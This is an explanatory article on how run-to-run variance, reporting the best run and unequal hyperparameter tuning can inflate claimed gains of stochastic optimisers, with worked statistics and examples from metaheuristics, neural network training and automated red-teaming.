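# Unequal tuning and run-to-run variance in comparisons of stochastic optimisers, and what they mean for claimed gains in AI training and red-teaming

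## What does it mean for one stochastic search method to beat another?

A stochastic search method looks for a good solution by trying candidates and building on the promising ones, with some of its choices left to chance. Engineers use such methods to plan delivery routes and lay out networks. Training a neural network works in broadly the same way, as does the automated search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. Researchers often publish modified versions of these methods, usually claiming that the new version beats an old one. But a method's results vary from run to run and depend on how much effort went into tuning its settings, and either one alone can make a new version look better when it isn't.

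### A search recipe with random choices

Many practical problems are too large to solve exactly. A planner who must decide which of 100 possible links to build in a telecommunications network faces 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. A heuristic searches for a good combination in the time available, without guaranteeing that it will find the cheapest. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) defines a metaheuristic as a problem-independent framework that provides guidelines for building heuristics for particular problems. Glover coined the word in 1986.

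Evolutionary algorithms are one family of metaheuristics. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, use network design to explain the best-known kind, the genetic algorithm. Write each candidate network as a row of 100 ones and zeros, one per link, where a one means "build it". A simple version then works like this:

1. Create a population of, say, 50 random rows and compute what each network would cost.
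2. Pick two parents from the population, giving cheaper networks a better chance (selection).
3. Cut both rows at a random point, swap the pieces to make two children, and flip a few of their bits at random (variation).
4. Compute the children's costs and put them in the place of expensive members of the population.
5. Stop if the time is up (the stopping rule). Otherwise go back to step 2.

The recipe leaves open the size of the population, the number of cuts and the number of flipped bits. Settings like these, which someone has to choose before the search starts, are called hyperparameters, and one full set of values for them is a configuration. Tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one that scores best. A run is one complete execution, from the first random population to the stopping rule, and its budget is the amount of cost calculations, time or money it may use.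 The seed is the number that fixes the random choices. Running the same program with the same seed and configuration should give exactly the same run, while a new seed gives an independent one.

How far apart can two such runs land? For one very simple algorithm mathematicians can answer almost exactly. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, studied a method with a population of one. It keeps a single row of n bits. At each step it makes a copy, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. The score is just the number of ones, so the best row is all ones. The average number of steps to get there is close to

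e·n·ln(n) − 1.89·n,

which, with the smaller terms added, comes to about 1,070 steps for 100 bits. The standard deviation is about a third of that. For large n the number of steps follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow runs. Applied to 100 bits, that curve has one run in twenty finishing within about 600 steps and one in twenty needing more than about 1,700. Two runs of the identical program differ by more than 300 steps about half the time. A researcher who ran this program once, renamed it and ran it again would have an even chance of seeing a gap that large.

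### What "A beats B" leaves out

The outcome of a run is a random variable. As Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss put it in *The Future of Experimental Research*, metaheuristics produce "result distributions, not numbers". The distribution depends on the method, the configuration, the budget and the problem. To say that A beats B is to rank two distributions, and the ranking can differ depending on whether it uses, for example, the mean, the median or the share of runs that reach some goal.

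*Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to compare methods. One fixes the budget and measures how good a solution each method finds. The other fixes a target quality and measures how much search effort each method needs to reach it. Fixing the target gives more vivid results, such as "ten times faster", but some runs never reach the target, and researchers have to decide how to count them. A common measure, the expected running time, divides the total effort across all runs, including failures, by the number of successful runs.

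The same two methods can rank differently depending on the step budget per run. Suppose all ten runs of method A reach the target at step 600, while five of ten runs of method B reach it at step 100 and the other five get stuck permanently. With a budget of 1,000 steps per run, A does better, taking 600 steps per success compared with (5 × 100 + 5 × 1,000) / 5 = 1,100 for B. If every run is instead stopped at step 100 and restarted with a new seed, B does better, because it takes (10 × 100) / 5 = 200 steps per success and A never succeeds.

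The ranking of real methods also changes as the budget grows. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues report that methods which build a statistical model of the problem during the search tend to do best on small budgets, and that evolution strategies, a relative of the genetic algorithm, become more competitive on medium and large ones. A badly chosen budget can also hide a difference. Hardly any run of the 100-bit algorithm finishes within 500 steps and nearly all finish within 2,000, so at either budget a moderately better rival would look much the same as the original. Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss describe a journal article that compared two algorithms using 50 runs of each and 200,000 evaluations per run, and concluded that A "outperforms B significantly" on five of ten test functions. They ask why 200,000, and whether 100,000 evaluations or a different number of runs would have changed the conclusion.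 The two algorithms also had different population sizes (20 and 200) and different crossover rates, so it is hard to tell whether the algorithms or their settings explain the result.

Whether one method beats another also depends on the problem. Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems of 1997 showed that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, contrary to what some researchers had held in the 1980s. The theorems strictly apply only when the problems are arbitrary. The problems people care about have structure, so one method can still be better on a particular class of them, but that class needs to be stated.

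Anyone who runs a genetic algorithm runs a particular configuration of it, and Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues urge authors to distinguish the algorithm from its configuration. An experiment compares one configuration of the modified method (the variant) with one configuration of the existing method (the baseline). Any conclusion about the methods themselves is an inference from that comparison, and a poor one if the researchers chose one configuration more carefully than the other.

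To be usable, a claim that a variant beats a baseline must therefore specify the problems, the budget, how much tuning went into choosing the configurations, and the number of seeds over which the medians were compared. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) lists "our method is better" among the pitfalls of framing a hypothesis, because "better" can mean so many things that often no experiment could test it. The paper recommends specifying where, how and why the method works.

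### The same picture in AI

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make its errors small. The optimiser is the rule that changes the weights after each batch of examples. The learning rate, usually the first hyperparameter anyone tunes, sets how large each change is. Validation loss measures the error on data kept out of training. Unlike the genetic algorithm, the optimiser uses calculus to find which direction of change reduces the error. Chance still affects the search through the random initial weights and the order of the training data. A claim that a new optimiser "converges faster" is a fixed-target claim about two such searches.

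Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. In automated red-teaming, a program proposes a prompt, the target model responds, a judge (often another model) scores the response, and the program revises the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. This is nearly the same loop as a genetic algorithm. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or goals that count as successful under a stated rule. Whether that rule captures real misbehaviour is a separate problem.

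| | Evolutionary search | Training a network | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a design or a route | a set of weights | a prompt or conversation |
| Score | cost | validation loss | attack success rate |
| Typical hyperparameters | population size, mutation rate | learning rate, batch size | prompts per round, number of rewrites |
| Sources of chance | first population, parents, cuts, flips | initial weights, data order | starting prompts, sampled wording |
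| Typical budget | evaluations | training tokens, computing time | queries to the target model |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training systems by trial, error and reward, treats the baseline as an experimental control and recommends giving it at least as much tuning care and computing as the proposed method. Its model sentence for a paper reports that every algorithm was tuned with 30 validation runs, and that the final results use fixed hyperparameters and five seeds not used in tuning.

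### Hooker's track meets

People have compared optimisation methods for about as long as they have had computers to run them. In *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017) begin their history with a 1953 study of three methods for linear programming, and date the first guidelines for such tests to 1979. Evolutionary methods became very popular after 1989. Variants multiplied, and so, according to Sörensen and colleagues, did extraordinary claims that were not always supported by evidence.

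Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, attacked the way most experiments on heuristics "resemble track meets". An investigator races a new idea against known algorithms on standard problems, publishes if it wins and writes it off if it loses. Hooker considered tuning a worse source of unfairness than differences between computers, which can be avoided by using identical machines. If an author adjusts the new code to suit the test problems, it is unclear whether the author should also adjust the competing code, and how much adjustment would be equivalent. Using a plain "vanilla" version of each program does not solve this, because somebody has to pick the vanilla settings for the new one, and no developer will pick settings that do badly on the current benchmarks.

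Hooker argues that the benchmarks are also biased. A test problem typically enters the literature in a paper whose algorithm solved it well, and later algorithms get published if they do well on the accepted problems, so problems and algorithms are selected to suit each other. Also, when two programs each combine many techniques, comparing their performance doesn't show which technique made the difference.

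Hooker's remedy was the controlled experiment. In one example, he and a co-author studied programs that check whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. These programs repeatedly guess a value for one variable and simplify the formulas, using a "branching rule" to pick the variable. The two researchers tested programs that differed only in this rule, to compare two explanations of why some rules work well. The experiments refuted the idea that good rules make the remaining problem more likely to have a solution, and agreed with the idea that they simplify it as much as possible. The programs were slower than some in the literature, so the study would have contributed nothing if judged on speed alone. Controlled experiments also remove the tuning question, since the settings become one more thing to vary and study.

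That answer works well for someone who wants to understand an algorithm. It is less helpful when the claim is that one method outperforms another, such as when a laboratory has to decide whether to adopt a new optimiser. Hooker allowed for this by reserving benchmarks for development, as distinct from research. Varying everything also takes a lot of computing. Rardin and Uzsoy describe a modest study of a genetic algorithm with eight problem features at two levels each, three examples of every combination, eight versions of the algorithm and five seeds. This requires 30,720 runs, which would take about 8.5 hours of computing at one second per run, or 84 years at one day per run.

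Hooker's complaint about unfair tuning would apply even to algorithms that give the same answer every time. The five seeds in Rardin and Uzsoy's count address the other problem, that a randomised method can give quite different results on the same task. Standards have risen since what Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss call the "good old times", when the mean of ten runs was enough to get an article into a journal. Incentives have changed less, and in *Metaheuristics "In the Large"*, Swan, Adriaensen and colleagues (2020) complain that it is still easier to get publications and citations for a method that "beats the competition" than for one whose workings are clear. They knew of only one replication study in the field, and its results were ten times worse than the original results.

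In their 2020 survey, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues write that a single run per problem is not enough and that comparing a tuned algorithm with an untuned one is unfair. They also quote a 1994 remark that the empirical study of algorithms was a relatively immature field, and add that this had not changed much in the 25 years since.

### Two faults in one example

Suppose a team adds a new mutation step to an evolutionary algorithm that plans delivery routes, and the step has no effect. The old and new versions both produce routes that average 520 km at the default settings and 500 km at well-chosen settings. In both cases, route length varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 km.

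Tuning asymmetry arises here because the team tries 40 configurations of its variant to find good settings but leaves the baseline at its defaults. A hundred runs of each give about 500 km against 520, a gain of 4 per cent, and anyone who reruns the same two configurations will find the gap again. Extra runs make the result look more reliable but don't correct the unequal tuning, which requires tuning the baseline too.

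Now suppose the team tunes both versions equally well, runs the variant ten times, and reports its shortest route against the baseline's average. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs comes out at about 485 km on average, an apparent gain of 3 per cent over the baseline's 500 km. Tuning the baseline further would not correct this error, but running the variant again would, because new runs will average 500 km. A team that makes both mistakes reports 485 km against 520 km, an apparent gain of nearly 7 per cent, even though the added step does nothing.

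## What is wrong with reporting the best run?

The team that ran its route planner ten times reported the shortest route, which is the one a customer would choose to drive. Seen this way, the best run matters more than the average, and researchers in evolutionary computation have argued in print about whether to report it.

### The dispute

Eiben and Jelasity (2002), in *A critical note on experimental research methodology in EC* (evolutionary computation), objected to the habit of calling one algorithm better than another because its average result is better. People with a practical problem, they wrote, often want the best solution they can get in a certain number of runs or days, and the average has little to do with that. They proposed measuring this "peak performance" by the best solution found. This gave authors a justification for reporting their best solutions, which they had been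 doing since long before 2002, as *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) points out.

How well reporting the best run can be justified depends on the user. Engineers who design a network once can leave the program running for a week and build the cheapest design it finds. A courier firm that replans its routes every morning has time for only one run, so it can typically expect an average result, and it may care most about the mornings when the run goes badly.

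Birattari and Dorigo (2007) answered in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm* that the best result cannot serve as a measure of an algorithm, because another researcher who repeats the experiment will not get the same one. They recommended the mean instead. They also granted that it is "perfectly legitimate" to run an algorithm N times and use the best result, and that a proper methodology should take this practice into account. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016) wrote in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation* that Birattari and Dorigo did not say how to do this, and tried to provide a method.

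The complaint about reproducibility also applies to the mean of 20 runs, though less strongly. If results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean varies from one set of 20 runs to the next with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. For the best of the 20, the figure is about 2.6, a little over twice as large. The more serious problem is that the best result depends on how many runs the researcher made. The best of 3 and the best of 20 therefore estimate different quantities, whereas the means of 3 and 20 runs estimate the same quantity with different precision.

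### What extra runs buy

For normally distributed results where higher is better, the best of k independent runs (best-of-k) has the average value

mean + standard deviation × c(k),

where c(k) is the average of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Where lower is better, as with route lengths, the second term is subtracted. The table applies the formula to two methods.

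| Runs, k | c(k) | Mean 50, s.d. 5 | Mean 48, s.d. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 60.8 | 65.3 |

The expected best score rises fastest over the first few runs. Going from one run to three adds 0.85 standard deviations, while going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.29.

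Suppose two teams test the same program under different names, and its scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. One team makes 20 runs, the other makes 3, and each reports its best. On average, the reported scores will be 59.3 and 54.2, a gap of about 5 points between two identical methods. These averages assume a normal distribution, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on it. Each of the 23 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the team with 20 runs has the best one with probability 20/23, or 87 per cent (ignoring ties). A reader who knows only the best score cannot correct for this, because a best of 59.3 suggests a mean of about 55 if it came from 3 runs and 48.5 if it came from 40.

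Reporting the best run can distort claims about speed much more. Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues report in *Experiments on Metaheuristics* that the time a good metaheuristic needs to find a solution is often close to exponentially distributed. For an exponential distribution, the fastest of k runs takes on average 1/k of the mean time. A team that compared the fastest of its ten runs with the baseline's average could therefore report a tenfold speed-up even if both programs were identical.

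The methods in the table's last two columns really do differ. The method with a mean of 48 is 2 points behind on single runs and slightly behind with two runs. From three runs on it is ahead, because its results are more spread out and each extra run has a better chance of landing far above the average. At 20 runs it leads by 3.6 points. Each ranking is correct for its own k, and the same kind of reversal occurs when researchers change the number of seeds in program search driven by language models.

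Chiarandini and colleagues ran two metaheuristics 30 times each on a graph-colouring problem, and the one with the better mean was also clearly more variable. They suggest that a user might prefer the more predictable one. Ivković and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that greater variability can be an advantage in a stochastic optimiser when the spread is on the good side of the distribution, since a user who makes several runs discards the bad results anyway. Chiarandini's caution is the better guide for the courier, who has only one run each morning.

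The figures for c(k) also depend on the shape of the distribution. Solution costs have a floor, since no route is shorter than the optimum, and Chiarandini and colleagues cite work in which they were fitted well by a Weibull distribution, which can have such a floor. In the earlier example, route lengths had a mean of 500 km and a standard deviation of 10 km, and the normal formula put the best of ten at 485 km. If the lengths instead follow the exponential member of the Weibull family, with the same mean and standard deviation, they cluster just above a floor of 490 km and the best of ten averages 491 km. For a thousand runs the normal formula predicts 468 km, which is below the floor and so impossible. The formula is adequate for showing how unequal numbers of runs distort a comparison, but best-of-k figures reported in a paper should be calculated from its actual results.

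### When best-of-k is the right measure

The best result from k runs is the right measure if the user will make k runs, all k count towards the budget, and the rival method also gets k runs.

"Run A ten times and keep the best result" can usefully be treated as a method in its own right. It takes ten times as much computation as A, and its results have a distribution whose mean, the expected best-of-ten, any other laboratory can estimate. Reporting that mean measures the peak performance Eiben and Jelasity cared about and largely meets Birattari and Dorigo's objection. One observed best-of-ten is only a single run of this new method, so it can mislead. For the two methods in the table, the one with the higher expected best-of-ten wins only about two in three comparisons of ten runs against ten.

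The right k can differ greatly between people working on the same system. A laboratory that can afford only one large pretraining run has k = 1 for that run, however many small runs it made beforehand. For someone attacking a chatbot, k is often large, because they can try many prompts and need only one to work.

Because users differ like this, Ivković and colleagues recommend reporting quantiles. For a cost, the 10 per cent quantile is the value that one run in ten matches or beats. If a single run reaches a given quality with probability p, at least one of k independent runs reaches it with probability

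1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single run has probability p of beating a given level, the best of k independent runs beats it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, this is 65 per cent for ten runs and 99.5 per cent for fifty. A second laboratory can check a reported quantile, and readers can use the formula to calculate how often the best of their own k runs would beat it. The 2022 follow-up ran seven algorithms 101 times on each of 20 test problems and used the 10 per cent quantile to measure peak performance. The best of seven runs beats that level about half the time.

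Ivković and colleagues still say that researchers should report a single best result if it beats everything known for a problem, as information about the problem. For example, a record-breaking route shows that a route of that length exists, though it is little evidence of how often the program that found it would find another as good. They would also accept best results in a statistical test, provided the researchers fixed the number of attempts beforehand and the advantage recurs over many experiments.

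### The restart-fair protocol

Giving both methods the same k is only fair when their runs cost the same. The general principle, as Chiarandini and colleagues put it, is that every algorithm in a comparison of solution quality gets equal computing resources. Lian (2025), in *Time-Fair Benchmarking for Metaheuristics*, proposes a restart-fair protocol to enforce this:

1. Fix an amount of clock time, T, for each problem.
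2. Measure τ, the average time one run of each method takes.
3. Let each method make k = T/τ independent runs, rounded down.
4. Report the best result of those runs, for the baseline as well as the variant.

Lian illustrates this with invented numbers for particle swarm optimisation, a metaheuristic in which a group of candidate solutions moves towards the best points found so far. An elaborate variant takes 50 seconds per run and the standard version takes 10. When both get 10,000 evaluations, the variant reaches an average objective value of 5.2 and the standard version 8.7, where lower is better. But the standard version can make five runs in the 50 seconds the variant needs for one, and the best of those five averages 4.1, which is better than the variant's 5.2.

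Whether a real baseline would catch up like this depends on its spread. With c(5) = 1.16 and normal results, the standard version needs a standard deviation of about 4 to get from 8.7 down to 4.1. With a standard deviation below 3, it would still lose to the variant. Restarts add almost nothing to a baseline whose results barely vary, even if each run takes little compute.

Lian also compares the expected running time to reach a cost of 5.0 and gives 20.5 seconds for the standard version and 25.9 for the variant. The second figure looks like a mistake. The variant's successful runs take 22 seconds on average, 15 per cent of its attempts fail, and Lian's formula adds the full 50 seconds for each failure. That makes about 31 seconds per success, which widens the gap between the two versions.

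Weise (2025), in *Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, lists as an advantage of clock time that it includes hidden work such as memory management and matrix operations. However, clock times depend heavily on the machine and whatever else it is running, and they stay useful for only a few years. Lian accepts that counting evaluations may remain appropriate where evaluations take most of the time, as in slow simulations. The same idea works with evaluations, model queries or money in place of seconds.

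Rounding down can also decide a close comparison. If T is 50 seconds, a method whose runs take 25 seconds gets two runs, while one whose runs take 26 seconds gets only one. Plotting the best result so far against elapsed time, as Lian recommends, lets readers see whether the ranking depends on the choice of T. The protocol does less about tuning. Authors following it should report the time they spent tuning and, where practicable, spread that time over the test problems, but a paper could meet the reporting rule and still compare a carefully tuned variant with a baseline at its default settings.

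### Estimating best-of-k from logged runs

A team that has logged n runs can estimate the expected best-of-k without making new batches of k. It can take every possible group of k runs from the n, note the best in each group, and average those bests. No program has to list the groups. If the scores in ascending order are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the estimate is

Σ x_j · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over j from k to n,

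where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score x_j is the best of its group whenever the other k − 1 members come from the j − 1 runs below it, hence the numerator. With five logged scores of 44, 47, 50, 53 and 58 and k = 3, there are ten groups. The best score is 58 in six of them, 53 in three and 50 in one, so the estimate is 55.7.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed this estimator to correct an earlier one. The earlier one came from *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which urged researchers in language processing to report the expected best validation score as a function of how many configurations they tried. The k attempts then differ in configuration as well as seed, but the arithmetic is the same. The earlier formula is equivalent to drawing the k runs with replacement, so one run can appear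 twice in a group. Groups with repeats contain fewer different runs, so their best scores are lower on average. In the five-score example the formula gives 54.6. Tang and colleagues proved that, for k above 1, its estimates are too low on average whenever the results vary.

Removing the bias doesn't make the estimate precise. The highest logged score has a weight of k/n. With 20 runs and k = 10, that one score has half the weight, and the runs contain only two non-overlapping groups of ten. At k = n there is only one group, so the estimate is the best run's score, which is the number Birattari and Dorigo objected to.

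Tang and colleagues tested the older estimate using distributions fitted to the scores of real neural networks on document classification and sentiment analysis, which let them calculate the true expected best score from k runs. They drew samples of 50 runs from these distributions and built a 95 per cent confidence interval for each sample by the bootstrap, which resamples the logged runs many times to see how much the estimate varies. By k = 20, the intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time. Resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one in the log, so it cannot show how much better an unseen run might be.

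The older formula could also rank models incorrectly. With 25 logged runs and k between 20 and 25, its estimates on average put a simple network above an LSTM (a network designed for sequences), although the LSTM's true expected best was higher. A cautious team would keep k well below the number of logged runs. Fifty runs contain ten separate groups of five, which is a reasonable basis for estimating best-of-5. Best-of-20 would need 200 runs to provide ten separate groups.

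### Real records and lucky measurements

All of this assumes that the score is exact. A route's length is the sum of its distances, so a 485 km route found by luck is still 485 km long, and the customer who drives it saves the fuel. The only mistake is to credit the method with a result it seldom achieves.

Many scores are estimates, though. A network's validation loss is measured on a limited sample of text, and a judge model may give the same response a different score if run again. Picking the highest score therefore favours candidates that were lucky in the measurement, and the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is. This is called the winner's curse. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several sample averages is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best candidate, and strictly higher unless the best candidate is certain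 to measure highest.

Suppose 20 candidates are all worth exactly 50 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The winner will score about 59.3, as in the table, but it is worth 50. Now suppose the candidates' true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 4, and the error has a standard deviation of 3. The scores still have a standard deviation of 5 (16 + 9 = 25), so the winner again scores about 59.3. This time 16/25 of its 9.3-point lead over the average is real, so it is worth about 56. If the true values had a standard deviation of 5 and there were no error, the winner would be worth about 59.3. The logged scores look the same in all three cases.

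Measuring the saved winner again on data not used to choose it distinguishes these cases. Running the search again with new seeds is a different check. The 485 km route would have the same length on a second measurement, but a new run of the planner would probably not match it. When the score is noisy, the winner can do worse on both checks. A search that uses a noisy score to decide which changes to keep makes this kind of choice at every step.

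## How does tuning only the new method create a gain?

Tuning also picks the configuration with the best score, so part of that configuration's lead may be luck. The rest is a real advantage over an average configuration, and it will persist when the chosen configuration is rerun. If a team tunes only the new method, the reported gain includes both parts, even though neither comes from the new idea.

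### Two identical methods

In a hypothetical comparison, researchers test a baseline against a variant that is the same method under another name. A configuration's true quality is its average result over many runs. Across configurations, it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, where higher is better. The researchers leave the baseline at an arbitrary configuration, so its expected quality is 0. For the variant, they try 20 configurations and keep the best.

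If each trial measured true quality exactly, the chosen configuration would on average be 1.87s above the mean, where 1.87 is c(20). But real trials are noisy. Suppose each configuration gets one run, and run-to-run noise also has standard deviation s. The two variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + s²) = 1.41s, and the best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 × 1.41s = 2.64s above the mean. Only half the variance in the scores comes from true quality, so on average only half of the winner's lead, 1.32s, is real.

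| | True quality of the chosen configuration | Its score in the tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one arbitrary configuration | 0 | 0 |
| Variant, best of 20, no noise | 1.87s | 1.87s |
| Variant, best of 20, noise of s | 1.32s | 2.64s |

For the route planner, suppose s is 10 km and an average configuration produces routes of 520 km. The tuned variant then scores about 494 km in the tuning runs, an apparent gain of 5 per cent. When rerun with new seeds, it returns to its true average of about 507 km, which is still 2.5 per cent better than the baseline because of the unequal tuning.

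More careful tuning makes this part of the error larger. With noise of standard deviation n, the chosen configuration's true quality averages c(k)·s²/√(s² + n²). Averaging four runs per configuration halves the noise, which raises the true quality from 1.32s to 1.67s and lowers the score from 2.64s to 2.09s. The score is then closer to the true quality, but the variant's unearned lead over the untuned baseline is about a quarter larger.

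Both effects appear in real tuning. *Sequential vs. Integrated Algorithm Selection and Configuration* (Vermetten, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts the distribution's shape as it runs. Eleven optional modules gave 4,608 versions of it. For each of 24 standard test functions, the researchers took the version that was fastest at its default settings and let a tuning program adjust three hyperparameters. The program could try 200 configurations with 25 runs each, and the researchers then ran its choice another 250 times. In those extra runs, expected running time was on average 6.3 per cent better than with the default settings. The scores from the tuning runs were off by 23.2 per cent on average, and this program's errors always made its choice look faster than it was.

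On five of the 24 functions, the tuned version was slower than the best version at its defaults, even though the default settings were among the candidates. To check whether luck could explain this, Vermetten and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from the recorded runs of a single configuration and kept the fastest of ten samples. The resulting error was about as large as that in the real tuning. More tuning still helped, and tuning 30 versions for each function and keeping the best gave a verified improvement of 24.7 per cent.

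### Change the settings, change the winner

The model assumes that an untuned baseline runs at an arbitrary configuration. Published settings should be better than that, since somebody chose them. Kazikova, Pluhacek and Senkerik (2020), in *Why Tuning the Control Parameters of Metaheuristic Algorithms Is So Important*, tested how reliable such settings are. They collected 20 configurations of four swarm algorithms from the literature. Some were the best found in large tuning studies, one of which had compared more than 25,000 settings. They ran each configuration 51 times on the 30 functions of a standard benchmark, CEC 2017, with 10 and with 30 variables, which made 60 problems. Then they compared the four algorithms three times, using a different selection of these configurations each time. The table shows on how many problems each algorithm significantly beat all three others.

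| Configurations used | Particle swarm | Bat | Firefly | Cuckoo search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to 10 variables | 29 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Suited to 30 variables | 8 | 0 | 13 | 33 |
| Worst overall ranks | 3 | 1 | 26 | 22 |

Each comparison has a different winner, and the differences were statistically significant every time. Cuckoo search used the same configuration in the first two comparisons, but its wins on the 10-variable problems rose from 0 to 22, mainly because particle swarm, which had won 28 of them in the first, ran in the second with settings meant for larger problems. The firefly algorithm used the same settings in the second and third comparisons, and its wins doubled from 13 to 26 because its rivals ran with worse settings in the third. A paper proposing the firefly algorithm could have claimed a clear victory from the third row without tuning anything.

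Kazikova and colleagues deliberately made the third selection a bad one, so the table doesn't show how often published comparisons go wrong. The first two selections are harder to dismiss, because a conscientious author could defend either. Settings that sources leave out can also matter. Some sources gave no speed limit for the particles, so the researchers tried limits of 6 and 40 with otherwise identical settings. The choice made no significant difference with 10 variables, but with 30 the higher limit was significantly better on 22 functions and worse on six.

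Some methods also gain far more from tuning than others. Crossley, Nisbet and Amos (2013), in *Quantifying the Impact of Parameter Tuning on Nature-Inspired Algorithms*, compared seven algorithms before and after tuning them with F-race, a program that runs many configurations side by side and drops those that fall significantly behind. They tuned on small sets of artificial landscapes and tested on newly generated ones, with 100 runs per landscape. These are the average errors across landscapes with different numbers of local peaks:

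| Algorithm | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Bees algorithm | 0.001 | 0.000009 |
| Harmony search | 0.011 | 0.00002 |
| Particle swarm | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.085 | 0.078 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| Bacterial foraging | 0.118 | 0.003 |
| Hill climbing | 0.266 | 0.072 |

Tuned hill climbing, the baseline and the simplest method here, has a lower error than the genetic algorithm at default settings (0.072 against 0.093), which would be surprising enough to publish. Once the genetic algorithm is also tuned, its error is about a fifth of hill climbing's. Tuning also moves bacterial foraging from sixth place to third, while evolution strategies, which had only two settings to adjust, drop from fourth to last.

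Tuning did not always help. When Crossley and colleagues changed the number of variables instead of the number of peaks, the genetic algorithm's average error rose from 0.42 to 0.53 after tuning. They also suspected that some of the settings chosen for the bees algorithm fitted the tuning landscapes too closely.

### Same name, same settings, different results

Equal settings don't guarantee an equal comparison either, because a program contains many choices that nobody lists as hyperparameters. In *Performance Comparison of Single-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms Implemented in Different Frameworks*, Ravber, Šmid and colleagues (2025) compared implementations of six well-known algorithms from 13 software packages. They gave every implementation of an algorithm the same settings and 15,000 evaluations, and ran each one 50 times on 12 problems. They scored the implementations with a chess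 rating system, in which the one with the better solution wins the game.

All 13 packages included differential evolution, which creates new candidates by adding differences between existing ones. Nine of the 13 implementations differed significantly from the code written by the algorithm's inventors, and the three best beat it. For particle swarm, Nevergrad's implementation lost to all the others, while EvoloPy's beat all but one. A new variant would therefore have a much weaker baseline to beat in Nevergrad than in EvoloPy, even if the paper describing it listed the same settings. Ravber and colleagues had to leave out several packages' versions of CMA-ES because they crashed or got stuck in endless loops. A rating based on wins is a poor measure of the size of a difference, so some of these gaps may not matter in practice.

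The largest comparison of this sort, *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), tested 294 implementations at their default settings. Most came from four Python libraries. The tests used 24 functions with 2 to 20 variables and took 1.41 million runs. On some functions, more than 30 per cent of the implementations did worse than random search. A few did worse than random search on every two-variable function, and the researchers think these probably don't work properly. Of two implementations of L-SHADE, a version of differential evolution, one was better on small budgets and the other on large budgets with many variables.

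Authors usually write and debug the variant themselves and download the baseline. They will notice if their own program does worse than random search, but they have less reason to investigate a weak competitor. Vermetten and colleagues recommend building new ideas as modules inside an existing framework, so that the variant and baseline share all their other code. Running random search alongside both takes little extra work and catches the worst failures.

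### Can everyone afford to tune the baseline?

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues offer three ways to make a comparison fair, depending on how much code and computing time the researchers have:

1. If the code for all methods is available, tune every method on every problem and compare them at their best.
2. If full tuning would take too long, try a few configurations of each method, spread evenly over the range of possible settings. No method will reach its peak, but this avoids very bad settings.
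3. If the researchers have only their own code, compare default settings with default settings. The new method's defaults can come from tuning it once over the whole set of problems.

Hooker's objection to "vanilla" settings applies to the third option if the new method's defaults were tuned on the test problems. Choosing the defaults on separate problems would be safer.

LaTorre, Molina and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research*, agree that tuning only the new method biases the comparison and that, ideally, researchers would tune every method. But they warn that this may take too much computation to be feasible. They add that standard benchmarks minimise the risk of bias because all the algorithms are tested under the same experimental conditions.

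Tuning every method can take a lot of computation. Vermetten and colleagues decided against it because giving each of the 294 implementations 20 configurations instead of one would have taken about 28 million runs. Most papers compare far fewer methods, though, and the first few trials help the most. In the noise-free model, a variant with 20 trials leads an untuned baseline by 1.87s. Giving the baseline five trials cuts that lead to about 0.7s, and giving it ten cuts the lead to about 0.3s. Researchers who can't run even this many extra trials can tune the variant less. The bias comes from the difference in effort, so giving each method three trials makes the comparison fair and takes fewer runs than the usual practice, though neither method may perform near its best.

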